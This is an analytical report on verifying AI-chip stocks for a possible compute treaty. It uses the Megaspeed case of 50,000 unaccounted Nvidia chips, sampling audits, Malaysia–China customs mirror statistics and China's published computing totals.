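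Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of them. That makes a very short chip balance:

136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 not found

The missing share was 37%, far more than breakdowns could explain. The true gap could have been smaller, because the calculation doesn't subtract chips that Megaspeed had lawfully resold or returned, or larger, because the import figure is a minimum.

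### How the count changed

According to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026), the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check. The statement doesn't give the number of chips they saw.

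Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes and Nvidia had met resistance when it tried to examine certain units (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing chips after the ban, bringing at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Nvidia model, into Malaysia in November 2025. That same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there.

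Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips, while Huang made the stronger claim that it "counted every one". If "substantially" meant 99%, 1,360 chips would still be missing, or 6,800 if it meant 95%. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses, so outsiders can't check the count.

Timing may account for some of the gap. If the 136,000 includes the November shipment and Nvidia finished its first count before the shipment arrived, those 17,544 chips would explain about a third of the 50,000. Nvidia could settle this by publishing the dates of its visits and the number of chips it counted on each.

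The visits are also in doubt. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of the eight said they had no Megaspeed hardware. There could be an innocent reason. The servers may have been moved out, or the operators may have known them under another tenant's name. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so many of the chips may have moved again, which would make the original count harder to check.

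### Investigations and a new census

Several governments are now looking for the same hardware. Singapore's police and customs have been investigating Megaspeed and other companies since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that a year later the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. Malaysia is investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

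On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had cooperated with American inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) adds that the company had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Five days later, the joint statement confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. He was more definite about smuggling in general, saying that, regretfully, he did believe smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips was going on (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

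On 8 December prosecutors tied Megaspeed to an existing case against people connected with the server builder Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, thinks this is the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The charges are against three individuals and have not yet been tested in court. They don't establish what happened to the 50,000 chips.

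### Seven serial numbers

An auditor can detect that chips are missing without counting all 136,000. Suppose the auditor has a list of the chips' serial numbers and locations, and 37% of the chips aren't at their listed locations. If the auditor picks seven serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all seven are there is 0.63⁷, or about 4%. The auditor therefore has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

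Baker's sampling formula gives the same answer. When the share of missing chips is small, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is about 3 divided by that share, almost regardless of how long the list is.

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 136,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 50,000 | 7 |
| 10% | 13,600 | 29 |
| 5% | 6,800 | 59 |
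| 1% | 1,360 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 136 | About 3,000 |

So a gap as large as the one Nvidia first reported would have taken very little checking to detect. A sample could also test Nvidia's later statement. If an independent inspector drew 300 serial numbers and found every chip, the inspector could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% were missing. As many as 1,360 chips could still be missing, which is 85 times the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

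A single missing chip wouldn't prove much. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 600 of Megaspeed's chips would fail annually, and a sample of 300 would probably include at least one that had failed. The inspector would then ask for the repair record.

Estimating the size of a gap takes more checks than detecting it. If an inspector looked for 400 chips and 147 were missing, the best estimate would be 50,000 missing in total, with a 95% range of roughly 44,000 to 56,000. That would be precise enough for most purposes and would require checking only 0.3% of the stock.

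The inspector has to choose the sample from the whole list. If Megaspeed could keep certain boxes closed, the result would describe only the chips in the other boxes. If an owner won't show a chip, a sensible rule would be to count it as missing until somebody sees it.

Inspectors are also more likely to discover that chips are missing if they choose serial numbers rather than buildings. Suppose the list places a quarter of the chips with two of eight operators, and neither operator has any. An inspector who visits two operators at random has only a 46% chance of visiting at least one of those two. An inspector who draws eleven serial numbers at random from the whole list has a 96% chance of picking at least one that belongs to a missing chip, but might have to travel to most of the sites to check them all.

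### Chips missing from the list

All of this assumes that the 50,000 missing chips are on the list, but published accounts differ on that point. Grunewald says that Nvidia looked for the chips and could not find them. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting and may describe the same event, for example if Nvidia reported only the chips it had found.

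If the chips were on the list but not in the buildings, a sample of seven would probably expose the problem. If they weren't on the list, only the comparison with import records would reveal them.

The December indictment describes another way to keep chips off a list. According to Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, a common number, that would be about 8,000 chips. The seller's books would list them under the Japanese company's name, so a sample of Megaspeed's recorded purchases could not include them. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker charged with him in March, signed a plea agreement in September.

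A tracing system would record a front company as the buyer unless somebody checked who controlled it. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia's Reckoning Exposes the Blind Spots of Global Supply Chains* (2026) therefore seems too confident in arguing that deeper traceability, shared data and enforceable audits would have prevented the Megaspeed diversion altogether. It also treats the diversion as fact, though no court has established that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

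### Enough electricity for the chips

The earlier part of the Super Micro case suggests a check that requires no list, which is to compare the data-centre capacity that shipped servers would need with the capacity of the country receiving them. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, summarises the March indictment, which accused three men of conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, allegedly through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok company reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

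A rough calculation gives a figure close to the 100 megawatts. Megaspeed's imports were worth about $34,000 per chip, and at that price $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, all of them would need about 90 to 100 megawatts. The newest models need more. If Thailand had 300 megawatts in total, one little-known buyer would have needed about a third of the country's capacity, most of which other companies were presumably already using.

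A seller could do this calculation before shipping. It could ask the buyer which data centre would house the servers, and ask the data centre's operator whether it had reserved the power for them. A treaty body could compare each state's declared chips and imports with its data-centre capacity in the same way.

However, power is only a plausibility check. It works when an order is large for the country, as it was in Thailand, but could easily miss a few thousand extra chips in a country with a large data-centre industry. A power contract shows that a building could run the chips, but doesn't prove they are there. A shortage of power doesn't prove smuggling either, because the chips may be in storage. Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips would have needed 60 to 70 megawatts if they were running, but none if they were all in warehouses, as Nvidia's later account implies.

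The replica servers alleged in the same case are a reason to read each identifier from the chip itself, not from a label.

### Should a seller audit its own customer?

Nvidia has advantages as an auditor. It knows its products, should have their serial numbers, and can refuse to supply a customer that won't cooperate. It refused to supply Megaspeed months before the dispute over the 50,000 chips. An outside inspectorate would need Nvidia's data and probably its technicians.

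But Nvidia also had reasons to prefer a small gap. Megaspeed was a large customer, and in November 2026 it was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status that amounts to a public endorsement. Proof that tens of thousands of chips had gone missing could have exposed Nvidia to legal trouble and strengthened the case for tighter limits on its exports. Nvidia had also publicly dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales", as FDD notes. This doesn't show that Nvidia miscounted on purpose, but it does mean that a reader can't give much weight to "substantially all" without the numbers behind it.

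Another weakness is that a supplier may not tell the government when a customer resists inspection. Huang told the Senate that he couldn't immediately confirm whether Nvidia had told Commerce about Megaspeed's resistance to inspections in June 2025. An inspector employed by a treaty body would have to report a refusal, but a company can treat it as a commercial matter and stop selling to the customer. That prevents some further sales but doesn't get the boxes opened.

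A seller also can't see very far down the chain of buyers. According to Oreskovic, Huang said diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That is a fair point about who can stop smuggling, but it is also a reason not to rely on Nvidia to measure it. In his written statement, Huang said that no company alone can stop smuggling and mentioned Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Nvidia has deployed to help detect it. If the technology relies on signals from running chips, it will miss chips still in boxes.

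Megaspeed's census has a more obvious conflict of interest, since the company under investigation is paying for it. But the law firm involved has a reputation to protect, and the census could still be useful if the firm gave investigators every serial number, along with where and when someone read it. Even then, finding a chip in late 2026 wouldn't show where it was a year earlier. A complete match with the import records would be the strongest result, because chips that had gone to China for good couldn't be in the count.

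A treaty body could avoid most of these conflicts by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on chip sales. The seller would supply the data and the owner would let the auditors in, but neither would decide what the auditors report.

### Data and access for a treaty body

The treaty body would first need sales data for individual chips, with serial numbers. It would have to combine Nvidia's list with the server builders' lists, because Nvidia often sells a chip to a builder without knowing which server it will go into or who will buy that server. An inspector could then look up the 17,544 GB300s that arrived after the ban and see who sold them and whether they were ordered before June 2025.

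It would also need a record of every resale, confirmed by both the seller and the buyer. If chips changed hands three times and 98% of them were recorded properly each time, only 94% would have a complete record. For 136,000 chips, that leaves about 8,000 to trace by hand.

Finally, inspectors would need prompt access to every place where the chips might be, including warehouses and unopened boxes. In 2025 Commerce carried out an on-site check about a month after requesting Nvidia's records. A month is long enough for an owner to move many servers and show the same ones at two sites. Inspectors could reduce that risk by asking owners to freeze all transfers when a count begins and by visiting the main sites on the same day.

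Megaspeed's case would have required such access in three countries. The buyer was in Singapore, at least some of the hardware went to Malaysia, and the seller's records were in the United States. Each government has been investigating possible breaches of its own laws, and none has published a full count of the chips. A treaty body with inspection rights in all three countries could have started from one list and sent inspectors to look for seven chips.

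## Malaysian and Chinese customs records of the same server trade

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs should record an import. Statisticians call these paired figures mirror statistics. Comparing them is a bit like checking a shipper-receiver difference in nuclear accounting, but it doesn't require inspectors because both countries publish their totals.

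*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, more than six times the $0.6 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded. Juniewicz considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with chip smuggling.

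China's figure is larger than Malaysia's, as we would expect if chips were being smuggled. Sending restricted chips from Malaysia to China breaks American rules and, since July 2025, has also required a Malaysian permit, so exporters have good reason to hide them. But selling the chips inside China isn't illegal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so importers can often declare them openly.

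A treaty limiting China's chips would change those incentives, because Chinese importers would also want to hide chips and China's customs service might help them. The warning sign would then be an export figure larger than the import figure, and the test would work only if the exporting country kept honest records. If both sides left out the same chips, there would be no gap.

### Innocent explanations

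Some of the gap could come from freight and insurance, which import values usually include and export values don't. The International Monetary Fund long assumed that these added 10%, and later lowered the figure to 6%. Even 10% would only raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. Freight and insurance probably add less for AI servers, which are very expensive for their weight.

Middlemen's profits could explain more of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Malaysia recorded the manufacturer's price and China recorded the resale price, the $0.6 billion in Malaysia's records would appear as $0.9 to $1.2 billion in China's. Even with the highest markup and 10% for freight, about $2.5 billion would still be unexplained.

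Timing doesn't explain the gap either. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2025 and arrived in January would be in Malaysia's figure but not China's, which would make the gap smaller. Servers that left in December 2023 and arrived in January would make it larger, but if the trade was growing, there were fewer of them.

The countries named in the records are a bigger problem. China, like most countries, normally publishes its imports by country of origin, meaning the place where someone made the goods. Malaysia publishes its exports by destination, as far as the exporter knows it. The same trade can therefore appear under different partners:

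| Route | China records an import from | Malaysia records an export to |
|---|---|---|
| Made in Malaysia, sold directly to China | Malaysia | China |
| Made in Malaysia, sold through a Singapore trader | Malaysia | Singapore |
| Made in Taiwan, smuggled through Malaysia, origin declared truthfully | Taiwan | Nobody, or a false destination |
| Made in Taiwan, smuggled through Malaysia, origin declared as Malaysia | Malaysia | Nobody, or a false destination |

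The second route creates a gap without anyone lying, and some of this trade must exist because Malaysia has server factories. The third route is smuggling but creates no gap between Malaysia and China. If the figures follow country of origin, the gap includes smuggled Taiwanese servers only where the Chinese importer declared Malaysia as the origin. This is an extra assumption, though the importer could easily make that declaration because they may know only who sent the servers.

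Legal transit trade could have a similar effect. Trade statistics usually leave out goods that only pass through a country, so a server transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur might not appear in Malaysia's exports. The Chinese importer might still name Malaysia as the place the server came from.

Some of the servers may also have been legal to sell to China. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the American ban of April 2025. Under a fifth of those chips would account for the whole gap if they had arrived in servers that China recorded as coming from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded as going somewhere else.

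Public data could test several of these explanations. If the servers went through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia's recorded server exports to those places should be large enough to include them. China's customs service also records quantities, so an analyst could divide the value by the number of machines. An average of $3,000 would point to ordinary computers, and an average of $300,000 to AI servers.

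### How unusual is the gap?

Two countries' records of the same trade often differ widely even when nobody has misreported it. In 2010 the United States recorded about $365 billion of imports from China, while China recorded about $283 billion of exports to the United States. The American figure was 29% higher, largely because goods passed through Hong Kong and other places where traders raised the price. If the Malaysian and Chinese figures differed by the same proportion, China would have recorded about $0.77 billion of servers instead of $3.8 billion.

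The gap is enormous by that standard, but 29% is a figure for all trade between two very large economies. Figures for a single product usually differ by more, because one trading hub or one misused category can distort them. A fairer comparison would be between Malaysia's records of server exports to countries that can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, such as Japan or Germany, and those countries' import records. If those records matched and only China's figures were six times higher than Malaysia's, smuggling would be much harder to doubt.

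Another test is whether the gap was already wide in the first 18 months of the period, before exporters needed a Malaysian permit. If it was, fear of the permit rule can't be the main cause, though exporters might still have wanted to avoid American attention.

### From dollars to chips

Converting the gap into a number of chips requires a price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, which works out to roughly $31,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price and with the same mix of models, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 102,000 chips, equivalent to 180,000 H100s.

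The number of chips is lower if Chinese customs recorded resale prices. At 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, $3.2 billion would buy 51,000 to 68,000 chips. The number is lower still if some of the machines were ordinary servers.

Even so, the customs figures are useful, because Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents doesn't rely on them. The 180,000 would be about 27% of that total, which is plausible for one route. Adding the two figures together would probably count some servers twice.

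Ordinary discrepancies between countries' trade records limit what a treaty body could find with this test. Suppose an exporting country recorded $3.8 billion of AI servers sent to a treaty member, and the member recorded $2.95 billion. The gap would be proportionally no larger than the one between US and Chinese records in 2010, but at $31,000 per chip, it would be enough to hide about 27,000 chips.

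### Servers described as something else

Customs services sort goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that nearly every trading country uses. Code 8471.50 covers processing units for computers, so a rack of Nvidia's best chips can have the same code as a company's email server. Chips shipped on circuit boards often come under a code for computer parts, and chips shipped as bare components can come under another code. An exporter and an importer could honestly choose different codes for the same goods.

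Smugglers deliberately choose the wrong customs code. On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), the servers had been declared as "computer components". They were worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) and were on their way to another Asian country.

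Officers found 30 more servers in the same zone on 15 October, this time declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they were worth $12.2 million, or about $400,000 each. Customs officials believe one syndicate was behind both shipments and at least three other attempts.

Neither shipment would have counted as servers in Malaysia's statistics. If the June servers had been bound for China and the importer had declared them correctly, China's server imports would have risen by $13 million without any increase in Malaysia's server exports. If the importer had also declared them as computer components, the server figures would have shown nothing unusual.

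If goods are misdescribed to only one country's customs office, an offsetting gap should appear in another category. If $3.2 billion of servers had left Malaysia as computer parts and entered China as servers, Malaysia's recorded exports of parts to China would be about $3.2 billion higher than China's recorded imports of parts from Malaysia. Adding servers and parts together would then close most of the gap between the two countries' records. The offsetting gap would not appear if smugglers had also lied about the destination, or if the servers had passed through as transit goods.

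The two seizures come to less than 1% of the gap. To move $3.2 billion in loads of this size, smugglers would have needed about 250 loads in two years, or more than ten a month. That many loads could probably pass through a busy airport unnoticed, but such a large trade would more likely have included some much bigger shipments.

### Records of single shipments

Some companies sell records of individual shipments, with the names of the sender and receiver and a description of the goods. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, used such data to find 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and were worth about $13.4 million in total. AEOW/INPACT (2025) had used export data in a similar way to trace Nvidia chips through Vietnam and Malaysia.

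C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of contracts worth millions with companies that had no credentials. At that price, the $13.4 million of shipments would contain only about 440 chips.

That is about 0.4% of the value of the gap Juniewicz found. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade. The method catches only smugglers who name the product, so it would have missed both shipments that Malaysia seized. But investigators can use it to work out whom to question, which they can't do with a national total.

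Serial numbers are even better evidence. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre had a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules forbid shipping to China. Bloomberg had found the chips' serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, checked its records and found that it had shipped the server to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

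Gigabyte said it didn't know how the server had reached China. It hasn't named the customer, which had promised in writing not to divert the hardware. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same customer some smaller shipments. The data centre has links to Alice Huang, who used to control Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025.

Reuters had reported days earlier that companies linked to Huang had used AI equipment worth up to $270 million, much of it registered at the same site, as collateral for financing. Lenders want to know exactly which machines they can seize if a borrower doesn't pay. A treaty body could therefore check loan registers as well as customs forms, since a borrower can't easily use hidden hardware as collateral.

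The match covers only one machine, though, and it came about a year after the sale.

### Matching declarations of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires members to declare each year how much of certain chemicals they imported from and exported to each country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the importer's figure with the exporter's. For the most dangerous chemicals, with few exceptions, both governments must also notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer.

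The declarations for the more widely traded chemicals often haven't matched, usually for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons. Members have used different rules for when to count a mixture that contains a listed chemical. Some have missed traders who didn't know they had to report, or counted goods in transit that others left out. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January is counted as an export in one year and an import in the next.

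In 2008 the OPCW's members agreed that, for these declarations, imports and exports mean physical movements between countries, excluding transit. This removed one source of confusion, but companies could still fail to report. The OPCW also tolerates small differences. For the common industrial chemicals on its third list, it generally follows up only differences above 30 tonnes.

Inspectors can count chips exactly, so a chip treaty would need to allow much smaller discrepancies between two countries' records, as long as the parties first agreed how to treat transit, repairs and chips inside larger machines. The treaty could also require both the exporting and the importing country to give notice of every shipment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its most dangerous chemicals. If countries reported only annual totals, a smuggler would have up to a year before anyone compared the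 figures.

### Codes and serial numbers

A customs code for AI chips and the servers that contain them would remove much of the guesswork. Countries revise the Harmonized System only about every five years and have already settled the edition that takes effect in 2028, so a new worldwide code would probably have to wait for the edition after that. But countries can add their own digits to the existing codes at any time, and a few of them could start, beginning with the main exporters and trading hubs.

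The code would have to rely on something a customs officer can check, such as the model number or the presence of high-bandwidth memory. The code would make honest records comparable, but a smuggler could still declare the goods as "computer components".

The customs records would be more useful if both the export and import documents listed serial numbers. Suppose Malaysia's export documents listed 1,000 chips sent to China, and China's import documents listed 1,200 from Malaysia, including the same 1,000. Inspectors could look up the other 200 in the manufacturers' records and ask the original buyers what had happened to them. Freight costs, resale prices and exchange rates would not affect the comparison. Officers would still have to open some boxes to check the serial numbers, because those on the forms could be false.

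### Permits in Malaysia and licences in Washington

Malaysia's permit rule partly solves the transit problem. It covers transit and transshipment as well as ordinary exports of high-performance American chips, so the permit files should include legal shipments that the trade statistics leave out. Before the rule, Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to an interview with Malaysia's trade minister summarised by Fortune (2025).

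But the files cover only departures, and officials also need a list of arrivals to work out how many chips should still be in the country. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, notes that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres disclose their end users.

Trade figures are not enough to establish whether servers shipped to Malaysia stayed there. TrendForce (2025) relays a report that the final destination of Malaysia's imported AI chips was unclear. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, more than four times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, the $3.2 billion that might have leaked out over two years equals less than two months of arrivals. A delay in installing new servers could hide a loss of that size.

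In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry began checking with customs whether imported chips had since left the country, and if so, whether they had left legally. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that enforcement agencies would assist. A search of the permit files can find only the legal exports.

The United States may now be creating the missing list of arrivals. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that it issued a rule on chip exports to overseas data centres on 16 November. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters have since 19 November needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the seller has to report them. So American officials should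 receive either a licence application or a report for nearly every covered chip that legally enters those countries.

The licence requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries. If one Malaysian company sells its servers to another, no customs service records the sale, because nothing crosses a border. The new rule should produce a record if the parties obey it.

A second part of the rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence for chips that the sender knows will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent company. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Their applications could show who uses the chips, which Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose.

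A treaty body could use the American list of arrivals and the Malaysian list of departures to calculate how many of the newly arrived chips should still be in Malaysia. But neither government has to show its list to the other, and cooperation so far has been poor. In November, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

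The American list may also be incomplete at first. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Chips that reached Malaysia before the rule will appear in the new records only if someone reports moving them.

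## China's published computing total worked as a chip balance

Some of the servers that leave Malaysia unrecorded probably end up in China, whose government publishes a total for the country's AI computing capacity. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, told a press conference that the total had reached 1,882 exaflops (one exaflops is 10^18 operations per second) at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

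The announcement gave an official total for a whole country, so we can treat it as a declaration and test it with a chip balance. No treaty required it, though, and it didn't give the number of chips, their models or any addresses.

### From exaflops to chips

A computing total means little without its precision, the number of bits that a chip uses to store each number, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. The newspaper's account of Zhang's remarks doesn't state the precision. At the end of April the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave the same total as 1.88 million petaflops at 16-bit precision (a petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops). *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), published by the news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's next total, also at 16-bit precision.

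An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so China's total is equal to about 1.9 million H100s. Other precisions give very different results:

| If the total counts | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents in 1,882 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 | 0.95 million |
| 16-bit operations | 989 | 1.90 million |
| 32-bit operations | 67 | 28 million |

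The 32-bit figure can't be right, because companies had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The 8-bit figure is harder to rule out, even though the official label says 16-bit. Chipmakers often advertise double the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. An operator who copied that number from the H100's data sheet would report 1,979 teraflops and could still truthfully call it 16-bit. If every operator did so, the true total would be half the published one.

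Chinese figures have been hard to compare before. For 2024, the technology news site Laoyaoba gave a national total of 90 exaflops of AI computing, while the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur gave 725.3 exaflops, as the journalist 谷 reported. The eightfold gap could come from a difference in numerical precision or in which chips they counted.

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of computing. Much of that gap exists because the Top500 uses a more demanding standard, under which the 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230, and because China has stopped submitting its best machines.

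### A total that keeps moving

The ministry put the total at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June and 2,592 at the end of September (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). A second official series comes from China's data authorities. The head of a state data institute, quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026), gave 2,400 exaflops for the end of June, up 50.9% from the end of 2025, which implies about 1,590 then. The National Data Administration later gave 2,450 for the end of July (高 and 向, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*).

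| Date | Ministry (exaflops) | Data authorities (exaflops) | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | – | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,400 | 2.21 or 2.43 million |
| July 2026 | – | 2,450 | 2.48 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | – | 2.62 million |

The two series agreed in March, but by June they were 215 exaflops apart, or about 217,000 H100-equivalents. The agencies may count different facilities or add new data centres to their totals on different dates, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either is hiding anything. A treaty would have to specify which agency makes the declaration.

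Even China's government may not know the exact total. In March its national monitoring platform covered 1,370 of the 1,880 exaflops. By July it covered 1,450 of 2,450, so the part outside the platform had nearly doubled to 1,000 exaflops, or about a million H100-equivalents. For that part, the government presumably relies on what operators and local officials report.

The scope of the total is also unclear. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2025), a state research institute, gave a total of 788 exaflops for June 2025 in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. The figure appears alongside a count of racks in computing centres "in use", which suggests that it excludes chips that haven't been installed. But the report also quotes a figure for Shenzhen that includes data centres under construction. If the national total included some of those, it would count chips that hadn't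 arrived. None of the announcements mentions military computers.

### Building the expected stock

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, is the most complete public estimate of China's chips. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but about a million of those come from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a territorial balance leaves out. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and domestic production and Epoch AI's for smuggling, all to roughly the end of 2025.

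| Term | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 1.97 million | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Home production | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled imports | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Exports | – | 0 | – |
| Retired chips | – | Not estimated | – |
| Expected stock | 4.9 million | 2.03 million | |

Three quarters of the legally imported chips are Nvidia H20s. Each has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million of them add 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk warns that this figure understates their usefulness, because the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth and may be better than an H100 at running trained models. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestically made capacity. The balance counts exports as zero, following Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), which assigns all of Huawei's Ascend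 chips to Chinese customers because there is no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

The number of chips depends heavily on which ones are counted. CAICT cites an IDC figure of more than 2.7 million accelerator cards sold in China in 2024, of which over 820,000 were Chinese. That leaves nearly 1.9 million foreign cards in one year, almost as many as ChinaTalk counts for all legal imports since 2020. IDC probably included many weaker cards that ChinaTalk left out.

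How closely China's published total matches the expected stock depends on the date. At the end of 2025, the total was equivalent to 1.61 million H100s, 420,000 (21%) less than expected. At the end of March it was 1.90 million, 120,000 (6%) less. The March figure may be the fairer comparison, because with Epoch AI's three-month delay between sale and use, chips acquired by December would have been running by the end of March. But nobody has measured that delay for smuggled chips or Ascends, and changing it by three months changes the gap by 300,000 H100-equivalents.

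The published total also seems too large to consist only of legal imports and Chinese-made chips. Together, those come to 1.37 million H100-equivalents, or 1.67 million if both estimates are at the top of their ranges. The remaining 230,000 to 540,000 could come from smuggled chips, chips made early in 2026, or inflated reporting. Chinese operators can report smuggled chips without breaking Chinese law.

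### What a match would be worth

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing capacity, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the 2.03 million in the table and the 1.90 million that China reported for March. But the implied total and the table's are hardly independent, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for Nvidia and Huawei chips largely from Epoch AI's data.

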